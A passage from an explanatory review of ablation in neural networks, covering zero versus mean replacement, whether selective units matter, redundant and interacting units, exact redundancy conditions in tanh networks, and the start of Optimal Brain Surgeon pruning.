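Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama show in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* that the choice of replacement can greatly change the measured damage. They divide the damage into lost information and added noise, and propose peak ablation, which replaces each neuron's activation with its most common value. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1 per cent to 51.3 with peak ablation, 49.7 with the mean and 48.0 with zero. It fell to between 17.9 and 27.0 when the replacements were activations taken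 from random or machine-generated text. All of these methods remove the neurons' information about the current text, so the differences in accuracy must come from what the replacements add.

### Zero against the mean in experiments

When the output is linear and damage is measured as squared change, replacing units with their mean activation can never do more damage than replacing them with zero. But when Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of channels from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using the mean was significantly more damaging, so they used zero in their main experiments.

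The explanation may lie in how often ReLU units are off. Consider a unit that is 0 on 90 per cent of inputs and 10 on the rest, so that its mean is 1. With an outgoing weight of 1, the two replacements compare as follows:

| Measure of damage | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared change | 10 | 9 |
| Average absolute change | 1 | 1.8 |
| Share of inputs affected | 10% | 100% |

The mean is better by squared change but worse by the other two measures, because it leaves the unit slightly on for every input where it should be off. Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't have to follow squared change. They note that clamping a unit to an unlikely value would probably hurt performance, but they didn't test whether this explains their result.

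The evidence from language models is mixed:

- *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B that matter for school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 with zero and 36.3 with the mean, a difference well within the variation between samples.
- Han and colleagues found zero more damaging for language and physical reasoning, and the mean more damaging for formal and social reasoning.
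- Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, zeroed the 1 per cent of units that respond most to a grammatical construction. Averaged over seven models, accuracy fell by 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The selected units also mattered more than random ones under mean ablation.
- *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes zero as the harsher method. When it kept only selected heads and zeroed the others, the share of accuracy that the model retained varied more than with the mean.
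- Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found the mean much less stable. They studied models that score a chatbot's answers, and ablated neurons with high average activations. Across 18 combinations of model and training goal, the mean left lower accuracy than zero in nine and higher accuracy in the other nine.

Some of this disagreement is expected. If a unit's activations centre on zero, as Pochinkov and colleagues report for most attention neurons, replacing them with zero is almost the same as replacing them with their average. If the average is far from zero, the results depend on the inputs used to compute it, on the score, and on how later layers respond to a shift of that size.

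Zero and mean ablation can give very different results. In one SmolLM2 reward model with 360 million parameters, trained to favour both helpful and harmless answers, accuracy was 50.9 per cent after zero ablation, about what random guessing would give. After mean ablation it was 6.7 per cent, meaning the model nearly always scored the wrong answer higher. Both methods remove the same information about the input, so the 44-point difference comes entirely from the choice of constant.

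## Do the units that matter most have recognisable functions?

Removing a unit shows how much it matters, but not what it does. Researchers usually describe a unit by what activates it, and many image classifiers have units that respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as beds or waterfalls. In 2018, researchers began to disagree about the intuitive assumption that classifiers depend most on these units.

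### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly a unit prefers one class with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and b is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 8 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2), or 0.6. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

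One study removed units one at a time from three networks and compared each unit's selectivity with the change in test loss. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1, and removing many of the highly selective units hardly changed the loss. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, selective channels mattered no more than the others.

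The class selectivity index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about many classes. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results. They concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading, and that selective units may even be harmful.

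The evidence that selectivity does harm was weaker. It came partly from batch normalisation, which helps training and also made channels less selective, but batch normalisation has many other effects. Removing units from a trained network can't show whether selectivity is harmful either, because the rest of the network has already adapted to those units during training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this more directly by changing selectivity during training.

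### Large losses on single classes

Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy doesn't show most of what a selective unit does. Other units behaved like their bed unit, which mattered little overall but a lot for youth hostels. In the same network, an older image classifier called AlexNet, removing any one unit from the convolutional layers they examined lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. But for more than half of the units in the last of these layers, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

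Each class had only 200 test images, so the largest of a unit's 365 class losses will look fairly large by chance even if the unit has no speciality. Zhou and colleagues checked whether this explained the losses by removing random directions, which are mixtures of all the units in a layer. They rotated the layer's activations onto random new axes, zeroed one axis and rotated back. Removing a random direction generally did less damage to its worst-hit class than removing a unit did, so the losses were not just a result of picking the worst class.

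They also removed several units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

Zhou and colleagues described selectivity as a good predictor of the largest loss that removing a unit causes in any one class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, called the link significant but relatively weak. They put the rank correlation at about −0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in ranking. The correlation is negative because losses are counted as negative changes. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant for every class.

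A unit's preferences seem to be a better guide to which classes its removal hurts. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model on the units of three networks to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most. On two other networks, it predicted the right class out of 365 for 38 to 39 per cent of the units.

### Comparing units within a layer

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, offered a different explanation for the original result. They thought that removing single units reveals too little, because other units can often compensate. So they ranked units by how much information each one's state (on or off, for a ReLU) gives about the class, removed them cumulatively from the bottom or the top of the ranking, and measured the test error.

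When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a digit classifier together, removing the least informative units first did more harm than removing units in random order, and much more if the network had been trained with dropout. Nearly all of the least informative units were in the first hidden layer, which extracts general features that the second layer combines, so this result doesn't show that uninformative units matter more within a layer. When they ranked each layer of their ReLU networks separately, removing the most informative units generally did more harm than removing random ones.

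A relationship can reverse in this way whenever layers differ in both selectivity and importance. Suppose three first-layer units have these values, and three second-layer units have those below them:

| Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 8, 9, 10 points |
| Second | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1, 2, 3 points |

More selective units matter more within each layer, but across all six units the most selective ones matter least. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and Amjad and colleagues argue that it reconciles their findings with those of Morcos and colleagues.

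That may be right for the digit classifier, but it can't be the full explanation for the convolutional networks. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlations layer by layer and found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones. Those networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues themselves found only a weak relationship in networks with batch normalisation or sigmoid units. So the positive relationship within layers holds only for some kinds of network.

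There are also cases that no score for single units can handle. Amjad and colleagues imagine two on–off units, where the correct class is "yes" if exactly one of them is on. If all four combinations are equally common, knowing the state of one unit doesn't help predict the class, so both units get a score of zero. But together they determine the class, and a network that computes it from them needs both.

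When they pooled units or classes, both groups that replied reproduced the finding that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall performance. Selective units are still worth studying, however, because removing some of them badly damages performance on particular classes.

### Networks that memorise

The replies did not address Morcos and colleagues' further claim that networks which memorise their training data depend more on individual units. The team shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a network could learn the shuffled examples only by memorising them. They then removed units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training data. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true ones.

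Their explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be in use in a memorising network. Dropout protected these networks only up to about the share of units dropped in training. Those trained with 20 per cent of their units switched off, for example, tolerated losing about 20 per cent and then deteriorated quickly. Presumably they had stored only enough copies of what they memorised to cope with the units dropped during training.

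The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data, the five that did best on new images were more robust to the removal of units than the five that did worst. However, Morcos and colleagues had varied the learning rate to get networks of different quality, and this could have affected robustness and accuracy separately. In another test, they trained networks with 96 combinations of settings and scored each network by the area under its curve of accuracy against units removed. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. The score is a useful sign of how well a network has learned, at least on small image tasks, but it describes the whole network and doesn't show what any unit does.

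### Units that have learned something

One way to guess a unit's importance without removing it is to look at what it prefers. Meyes and colleagues tried another way, looking at how far training had changed the unit's incoming weights. The units in their small digit classifier varied greatly in importance. Removing one first-layer unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 points and ruined recognition of 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly on the digit 1, and removing a third lowered it by only 1.4 points.

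A statistical test checked whether each unit's incoming weights before and after training could have come from the same distribution. Across 400 units in 20 networks, removing a unit generally caused a larger loss if its weights had changed more. In the first network, the distributions for four units had not changed significantly, and all four units were among the least important.

One likely reason is that a ReLU unit that is almost always off gets almost no gradient, so training leaves its weights near their starting values, and removing it changes little. If so, the test mainly identifies units that never learned much, which is useful for pruning but doesn't show what the other units learned. It could also miss a unit whose weights had swapped places, since their distribution would be unchanged.

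A large removal effect does not prove that only the removed units could perform a function. Meyes and colleagues damaged the two layers of VGG-19 where removal did most harm, then retrained the network while keeping every layer before the damage fixed. The network recovered quickly, and even after the heaviest cuts it came back to within 4 percentage points of its original top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among its five best guesses. It had relied on the removed filters before the damage, but the remaining ones could supply most of what the task needed.

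### Specific damage in language models

Language models allow a broader test, because the same model does many kinds of task. Han and colleagues sorted their 46 tasks by the brain network thought to support each in people. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they replaced the activations of the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task, about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons, while the model did a different task. They never counted the damage to the task they had used for selection, since a neuron chosen for its effect on a task is bound to affect it. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

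| Neurons selected from | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning tasks | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning tasks | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning tasks | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Counterfactual replacement probably exaggerates these losses, but it does so in both columns.

The neurons selected for other kinds of task are a stricter control here than random neurons, most of which matter little for any task. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used random units as the control in their study of grammar. That comparison shows that the selected units matter, but it can't show that they matter more for grammar than for arithmetic.

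The models' mistakes were consistent with the figures. Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly kept their ability to reason. Without the physical reasoning neurons, they wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

The neurons for "physical reasoning" may not have to do with physics. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples and a fixed choice of one-word answers, so replacing neurons that handle this format would impair performance on all seven. Han and colleagues found that similar meanings in the prompts could not fully explain which tasks shared neurons. The smaller GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, also showed no separation between the three kinds of reasoning. Both results make it less likely that the prompts' subject matter explains the shared neurons, but the shared format still could.

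### Five neurons that collapse a model

Damage can also be completely general. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied two models that describe images in words. In LLaVA-1.5-7b, masking five of roughly 352,000 hidden units stopped the model producing any text. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 2 or 3 to between 7,000 and 10,000. The same five units, three in the second layer and two in the second-to-last, caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object tested.

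The four neurons in the paper's headline result are coordinates of a feed-forward block's output, not hidden units. Each coordinate sums contributions from all 11,008 hidden units in its layer, so masking a coordinate removes a small part of what every unit contributes.

How Lu and colleagues chose the five matters for what the result means. They showed the model 300 images of each kind of object with the prompt "Describe the object in this image", scored every unit, and masked units from the top of the ranking until the model failed. The score was

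|gradient|^α × |activation|

averaged over the images. For LLaVA they set α to 0, which turns the gradient term into 1 and leaves only the size of the activation. So they selected the units with the largest signals, without first estimating which ones affected the output.

A unit that ranks at the top for every kind of object may well have a large activation whatever the image shows. Masking it would then remove a large constant that later layers depend on, much like zeroing the nearly constant unit with a large outgoing weight. Replacing the five activations with their averages would test this.

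The search also stopped at the first collapse, so it doesn't show that all five units are needed. As Lu and colleagues masked the first four, the descriptions gradually matched the images less well, while perplexity stayed stable. Perplexity jumped only when they masked the fifth. Masking the fifth unit alone might cause the collapse, or the damage might have to build up over several units. Five units have only 31 possible combinations, so testing them all would be easy. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their set may not be the smallest.

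As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen units several times and report a negligible effect, but give no figures. This rules out the possibility that masking any five units would have the same effect as masking the top five. But five random units will almost never include one with an exceptionally large activation, so the control can't distinguish the effect of removing a large signal from that of removing a special function. A better comparison would be with the units ranked just below the top five.

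The other model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after Lu and colleagues had masked between 1,200 and 10,600 units, depending on the object. They take this as a sign that it is more robust, but they ranked its units with α set to 1, so the two models' counts come from different rankings. If they had ranked InstructBLIP's units by activation alone, it might have collapsed after far fewer were masked. They also call 1,200 units an extremely small fraction of the model, but they calculate that fraction by dividing by its number of parameters. As a share of the hidden units in a language model of this size, 1,200 is about 0.3 per cent, which is small but several times the share that Han and colleagues replaced.

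The experiment shows that a few units can be necessary for everything the model does. It shows little about what those units do, because a model that produces no text fails every task in the same way. Damaging the parts that process images was more informative. When Lu and colleagues masked 17 to 30 per cent of LLaVA's vision encoder, the model's text stayed fluent but no longer matched the picture.

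### From damage to function

Removing a unit may destroy an ability even if the unit doesn't perform that ability. Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) tests whether removing parts reveals what they do, using the MOS 6502, a processor that people fully understand because people designed it. The chip was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical one ran an early Atari games console. Engineers had reconstructed all 3,510 transistors from photographs of the chip and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

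Jonas and Kording treated three games as the processor's behaviours and removed transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one of the games, but this doesn't show that those transistors are specialised for playing it. Transistors carry out small general steps, such as adding two digits or storing one, that any program can use. Suppose only one of the games adds numbers large enough to need a carry. Breaking the circuit that handles carrying would then stop that game and leave the other two running, even though the circuit isn't specific to games.

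The same mistake is possible with Zhou's bed unit. Removing it hurt classification of "youth hostel" most, but the unit responds to beds, which help to identify hostels. In another case, removing a unit most hurt classification of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. It would be hard to guess from that list that the unit responds to trade signs on a white background.

Testing other tasks helps if the tasks distinguish between possible functions. If a circuit handles carrying, removing it should disrupt every program that needs a carry and no others. If the circuit belongs to one game, removing it should disrupt that game even when no carry occurs. Zhou and colleagues had evidence of this kind for a unit that responds to wheels. Removing it did the most damage to classes in which wheels are an important part.

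If removing a unit damages one task and not another, the reason may only be that the first task is more fragile. Suppose two tasks depend on the same internal signal, which has a strength of 10. The first task fails if the signal drops below 8, and the second fails if it drops below 4. Removing a unit that supplies 3 leaves a signal of 7, so the first task fails and the second is unharmed. The unit then looks specific to the first task even though both tasks use it.

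Removing a signal gradually can reveal whether two tasks depend on a shared resource. If the experimenter weakens the whole signal in small steps and the first task always fails before the second, for example at strengths of 8 and 4, this suggests that they do. Removing the whole signal at once would show only that both tasks fail, as in the collapse of LLaVA.

A stronger test, which neuropsychologists call double dissociation, requires one removal that harms the first task and spares the second, and another that does the reverse. A single shared signal can't produce this pattern, because any removal that brings the signal below 4 also brings it below 8. Han and colleagues found something close to a double dissociation between language and reasoning, since each set of neurons mattered far more for its own kind of task. This is good evidence that language and reasoning depend on largely different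 neurons.

If removing one group of neurons harms only one task and removing another group harms only a second task, that is not evidence of what those neurons compute. A microprocessor could show the same pattern, with one transistor needed only for one game and another only for a second game. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a neuropsychologist who collects computers damaged by hammer blows and discovers that those without a proper picture all have a broken video card. She has found the right part, but she doesn't know how it makes a picture. In a language model, a neuron that matters for addition might carry a digit, hold an intermediate result or mark that the next token should be a number. Distinguishing these functions would require tasks that need only one of them.

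## What do single removals miss when units duplicate, cancel or depend on one another?

Removing one unit leaves the others in place, so the result depends on what they do, as with the two redundant units that fed a capped output. To measure how much two single removals miss, we need the output of four versions of the network: intact, without the first unit, without the second, and without both.

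### The interaction of two units

The interaction combines these four outputs:

interaction = intact output − output without unit 1 − output without unit 2 + output without both

This equals the sum of the two separate removal effects minus the effect of removing both units together. If it is zero, we can add the separate effects to get the joint one. Here are three small networks in which both activations are 1:

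| Case | Output | Effect of removing unit 1 | Effect of removing unit 2 | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | min(1, h₁ + h₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dependence | max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Cancellation | 5h₁ − 5h₂ | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

In the redundant network, either unit is enough for the full output, so each looks useless when removed alone. Someone who deletes every unit with a removal effect of zero would delete both and lose the whole output. In the dependent network, the output needs both units, so removing either one does as much damage as removing both, and adding the two effects counts the same loss twice. In the cancelling network, the separate effects add up correctly, but both are large even though the pair contributes nothing.

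The size of the interaction also depends on what we measure. Suppose the correct output of the cancelling network is 0, and we record the squared error. The error is 0 with both units present, 25 with either one removed, and 0 with both removed. The interaction is then 0 − 25 − 25 + 0 = −50, even though their interaction in the output is 0. If we record only the loss, we can't tell whether an interaction comes from the network or from the formula for the loss.

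We can also start with both units removed and restore one. Restoring unit 1 raises the output by 1 in the redundant network but leaves it unchanged in the dependent network. For two units, the removal effect minus the restoration effect equals the interaction.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes these cases as logic gates: OR for redundancy, AND for dependence, and ADDER for contributions that add up. It proves that removal-type experiments find every member of the AND and ADDER gates but miss members of OR gates, while restoration finds the OR and ADDER gates but misses members of AND gates. Which units belong in an explanation therefore depends on its purpose. If two units are redundant, we need only one to keep the output but have to remove both to destroy it. If two units depend on each other, we need both to keep the output, and removing either one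 destroys it.

Testing every pair takes a lot of computation, since a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, or about 103 million pairs. Pairwise tests may also miss redundancy among three or more units. Suppose three units feed an output of min(1, h₁ + h₂ + h₃) and all three activations are 1. Every pairwise interaction is zero because removing any one or two of the units changes nothing, but removing all three lowers the output.

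### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers found the same problem in the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither rock made a difference. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined.

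Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that ablation experiments can miss causes that duplicate one another, because they apply the counterfactual test to one component at a time. His example has two neurons that both raise the activation of a third. Either one alone brings the third neuron close to its maximum, so removing only one has little effect, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

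Mueller argues that the misses from single removals may not be random, so they could matter even in a search through hundreds of thousands of units. If networks encode some kinds of function more redundantly than others, single removals will miss those functions in particular, and the resulting picture of the network will be biased as well as incomplete.

In addition to removing components, he recommends forcing a high activation on an inactive component and checking whether the behaviour appears. In the redundant network, this would reveal either unit's effect on an input where both are off. More varied inputs can also help. A neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms may both promote the names of countries. They would look redundant on questions about both subjects, but a question about rivers could separate them.

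Mueller also suggests searching over sets of components, and considers greedy search a reasonable compromise because testing every set is infeasible. Greedy search removes the component with the largest effect, then looks for the next largest with the first still removed. It works well when redundancy is partial. But when every single removal has zero effect, as in the redundant network, the first step provides no basis for choosing one unit over another.

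In preemption, unlike overdetermination, a backup component contributes only after another is removed. The rest of the network responds to the removal, and Mueller cites known examples of this in language models. He has no example of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and thinks effects are usually additive, with several components each supplying a part, so removing any one causes a measurable loss.

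### Six neurons for "an"

Shilov and colleagues have since found a good candidate in Llama-3.1-8B, among the groups of neurons they formed from gradient scores. It consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel sound, as the word after "an" must. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75 per cent. Without the six neurons, the top prediction is "crucial", with a probability of 33 per cent.

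To test the group, they used 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", without checking beforehand whether the six neurons mattered for those prompts. They zeroed different sets of hidden units in the six layers and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's prediction. In two of the tests, they did not zero four "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

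| Hidden units zeroed in the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| Six random neurons | close to 0 |
| All except the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |

So on these prompts, six neurons, together with four general ones, can perform almost as well as 86,016 hidden units. But removing the six did more damage than removing almost all the units in the six layers, including those six. On at least some prompts, the other units must therefore make the prediction worse when the six are gone.

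The single removals come from a separate experiment on 100 prompts. Shilov and colleagues chose prompts on which the group had passed their tests, zeroed all the other hidden units in the six layers except the "always on" ones, and tried all 64 subsets of the six neurons. These are some of the results:

| Neurons removed from the group | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
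| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The effect of removing one neuron, at most 0.07, should be compared with the 4.56 for removing all six. The 4.99 is not directly comparable with the means for single removals because it is a median over a different and much larger sample, in a network whose other units were still working. Choosing prompts on which the group mattered guaranteed a large joint effect, but not such small single effects.

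The neuron in layer 14 is by far the strongest. It recovers most of the group's effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can replace it, since those two alone bring the divergence down to about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome and the group still works without any one of them.

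Some or all of this redundancy may come from the softmax. Suppose a vowel word has only one rival, and each of six neurons adds 2 to the gap between their logits, which is 7 when all six are present. Removing one neuron reduces the gap to 5, which lowers the vowel word's probability from 99.9 to 99.3 per cent and gives a divergence of 0.004. Removing all six reduces the gap to −5, which lowers the probability to 0.7 per cent and gives a divergence of about 5. The neurons don't interact in the logits. They look redundant only because the softmax is nearly flat when one answer is far ahead, which is an example of Mueller's ceiling. Each neuron would be easy to find by measuring the logit gap, because removing it would lower the gap by 2.

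The published divergences and probabilities don't show how much of the redundancy comes from this source. Because the six neurons are all in different layers, later ones might also respond when an earlier one is removed, and the data can't rule this out. But the data do show that a search that removed one neuron at a time and scored each removal by divergence would probably have missed all six.

Gradient times activation can still find them, because Shilov and colleagues selected neurons by their rank on each prompt, which doesn't change when all the scores shrink together.

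Not every group is redundant. Another group, of seven neurons, copies a name from earlier in the text, and removing just one of them, in layer 23, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. We therefore can't tell from a group's joint effect whether each neuron in it is dispensable on its own.

Small groups of this kind also account for only a limited part of the model's behaviour. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, at least one group of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer, compared with about 3 per cent for shuffled groups. The share was 8.7 per cent for groups that explained at least four layers together, and 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. The true shares could be higher, because the method can miss groups. For example, it uses only the last token of each prompt, so it can't find groups whose neurons work at different positions in the text.

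### Units that matter through other units

Single removals can also miss a unit that another important unit depends on. Take a network in which unit 2 copies the activation of unit 1, and the output is

y = 1 − max(0, h₁ − h₂)

If h₁ is 1, then h₂ is 1 and the output is 1. Removing unit 2 lowers the output to 0. Removing unit 1 also turns off unit 2, and the output stays at 1. Unit 1 therefore has a removal effect of zero, even though unit 2 has an effect of 1 and gets its activation entirely from unit 1.

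Dependence does not always pass along a chain. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. His survival depends on ducking, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller expects such chains to be common in neural networks, because information can usually travel from one unit to another along many paths.

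He found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a set of features, which are directions in the model's activations that a second network learns to pick out. One feature, in an attention layer, promoted the next item in a sequence. But it had no inputs in their diagram, which included only components with a large enough effect on the final prediction.

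Mueller repeated the analysis but measured effects on that feature's activation instead of the model's output. This showed how the model builds up the feature. Features in the earliest layer detect particular numbers, those in the next layer detect sequences of numbers, and those in the layer after that detect increasing sequences. The new measure also brought in less useful features, such as one for numbers inside a certain style of citation. Including every local dependence would soon make the diagram too large to understand.

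### Conditions for exact redundancy

For one simple kind of network, we know every way in which a hidden unit can be redundant. The network has one hidden layer of tanh units and computes

f(x) = d + a₁ · tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₙ · tanh(bₙx + cₙ)

where a is a unit's outgoing weight, b its incoming weight, c its bias, and d the bias of the output. Sussmann proved in 1992 that a smaller network can compute exactly the same function if, and only if, at least one of four conditions holds. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, gives a step for each condition that removes unit i without changing the function:

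| Condition | How to remove unit i exactly | Effect of removing unit i without a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Its outgoing weight is zero: aᵢ = 0 | Delete it | 0 |
| Its incoming weight is zero: bᵢ = 0 | Delete it and add aᵢ · tanh(cᵢ) to d | aᵢ · tanh(cᵢ) on every input |
| Another unit j has the same incoming weight and bias | Delete it and add aᵢ to aⱼ | aᵢ · tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ) |
| Another unit j has the same incoming weight and bias with opposite signs | Delete it and subtract aᵢ from aⱼ | aᵢ · tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ) |

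The subtraction in the last row works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Merging two units can also produce a unit that we can delete. The two units in the cancelling pair from before have the same incoming weight and bias but outgoing weights of 5 and −5, so they merge into one unit with an outgoing weight of 0, which we can then delete.

Removing a unit is guaranteed to have no effect only if its outgoing weights are already zero. Removing a duplicate or constant unit can have a large effect, even though a network without that unit could compute exactly the same function.

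The conditions for zero, constant and duplicate units apply to any feed-forward layer, whatever its activation function. Only the condition with opposite signs relies on tanh being an odd function, meaning that tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Deeper networks have other kinds of redundancy, which nobody has fully catalogued.

Random weights would almost never match exactly, but training isn't random and might favour networks close to such a match. Farrugia-Roberts measures this closeness by the smallest number of hidden units a network would need if each of its weights could first change slightly. Finding the exact number is NP-hard, because there can be a vast number of ways to group units that are nearly alike. A simple greedy grouping gives an upper bound, and ordinary networks may be easier than the worst case. Whether trained networks lie close to such matches is still an open question. As encouraging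 evidence, Farrugia-Roberts cites a 2021 finding by Casper and colleagues that trained networks have many units with weak or correlated outputs, and that removing or merging these units reduces performance only slightly.

Exact redundancy seems to be rare unless training encourages it. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for it in ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained to classify handwritten digits. They used an optimisation solver to find units that are always off, or always on, for every possible image. They deleted the units that are always off. A unit that is always on is a linear function of its inputs, so if its incoming weights are a weighted sum of those of other always-on units, they could remove it and use those units to reproduce its contribution exactly.

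Networks trained in the ordinary way had no units that could be removed. With a penalty on the size of the weights, networks with 100 units per layer could lose about 19 units from the first layer and 11 from the second, and were slightly more accurate than without the penalty (98.14 against 98.00 per cent). With a penalty five times as large, they could lose 37 and 25 units, but accuracy fell to 97.14 per cent. These results cover only exact redundancy, and near-duplicates may be much more common.

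### Splitting a unit into copies

Merging also works in reverse. We can replace a unit that has an outgoing weight of a with k copies of it that have the same incoming weights and bias, and give each copy an outgoing weight of a/k. The copies together send on exactly what the original did:

k · (a/k) · h = a · h

If a unit with activation h and outgoing weight a is replaced by k copies, each with outgoing weight a/k, the network still computes the same function. But when the output is linear, removing one copy changes it by only a·h/k. For example, a unit with an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 6 has a removal effect of 6, while ten copies that split that weight equally have an effect of 0.6 each. Someone who deletes every unit with an effect below 1 would keep the original but delete all ten copies. Each copy's gradient times activation is also 1/k of the original's, even if there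 are nonlinear layers between the unit and the output.

If later units saturate, splitting a unit into two copies can make removing either copy have no effect. Suppose a unit with an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2 is the only input to an output capped at 1. Removing the unit lowers the output from 1 to 0. If we split it into two copies with outgoing weights of 1, either copy alone is enough to reach the cap, so removing just one leaves the output at 1.

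The copies don't need equal weights either. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) shows that their outgoing weights only have to add up to the original one. If we replaced the weight of 6 with weights of 100 and −94, the network would behave exactly as before, but the two units would have large, opposite removal effects. A removal effect therefore depends on how a particular network arranges its computation, and we can't work it out from the function the network computes. For the same reason, low scores in a wide network may reflect many units sharing the same work.

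### Removing a unit and adjusting the rest

Suppose two units always have the same activation h, and both have an outgoing weight of 1. Together they send 2h to the next unit. Deleting one of them halves that signal. But if we also double the other's outgoing weight, it sends 2h by itself, and the network behaves exactly as before.

Plain removal measures how much the existing network loses when a unit is removed and nothing else changes. Removal with readjustment measures how much it still loses after the remaining weights have changed to compensate, which shows whether the remaining units carry enough information to replace the missing one. In this example, the loss is half the signal without readjustment and nothing with it. Both results are correct, but only plain removal describes the network as it stands.

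Adding a unit's average contribution to the next layer's bias is a simple readjustment. Retraining can change far more, and it let a damaged VGG-19 recover most of its accuracy. A third method falls between the two and calculates the best correction directly.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced this method in the early 1990s under the name Optimal Brain Surgeon. It starts from a network that training has brought to a minimum of the error. The slope is zero there, so a small set of weight changes δ raises the error by about

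½ · δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian, a table of curvatures with one row and one column for each weight. Each diagonal entry gives the curvature for one weight alone, while each off-diagonal entry measures how a change in one weight alters the slope for another. These interactions between weights make compensation possible.

Deleting weight q means changing it by −w_q. Among all the sets of changes that do this, Optimal Brain Surgeon picks the one with the smallest rise in error:

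δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · (column q of H⁻¹)

rise in error = w_q² / (2 · [H⁻¹]_qq)

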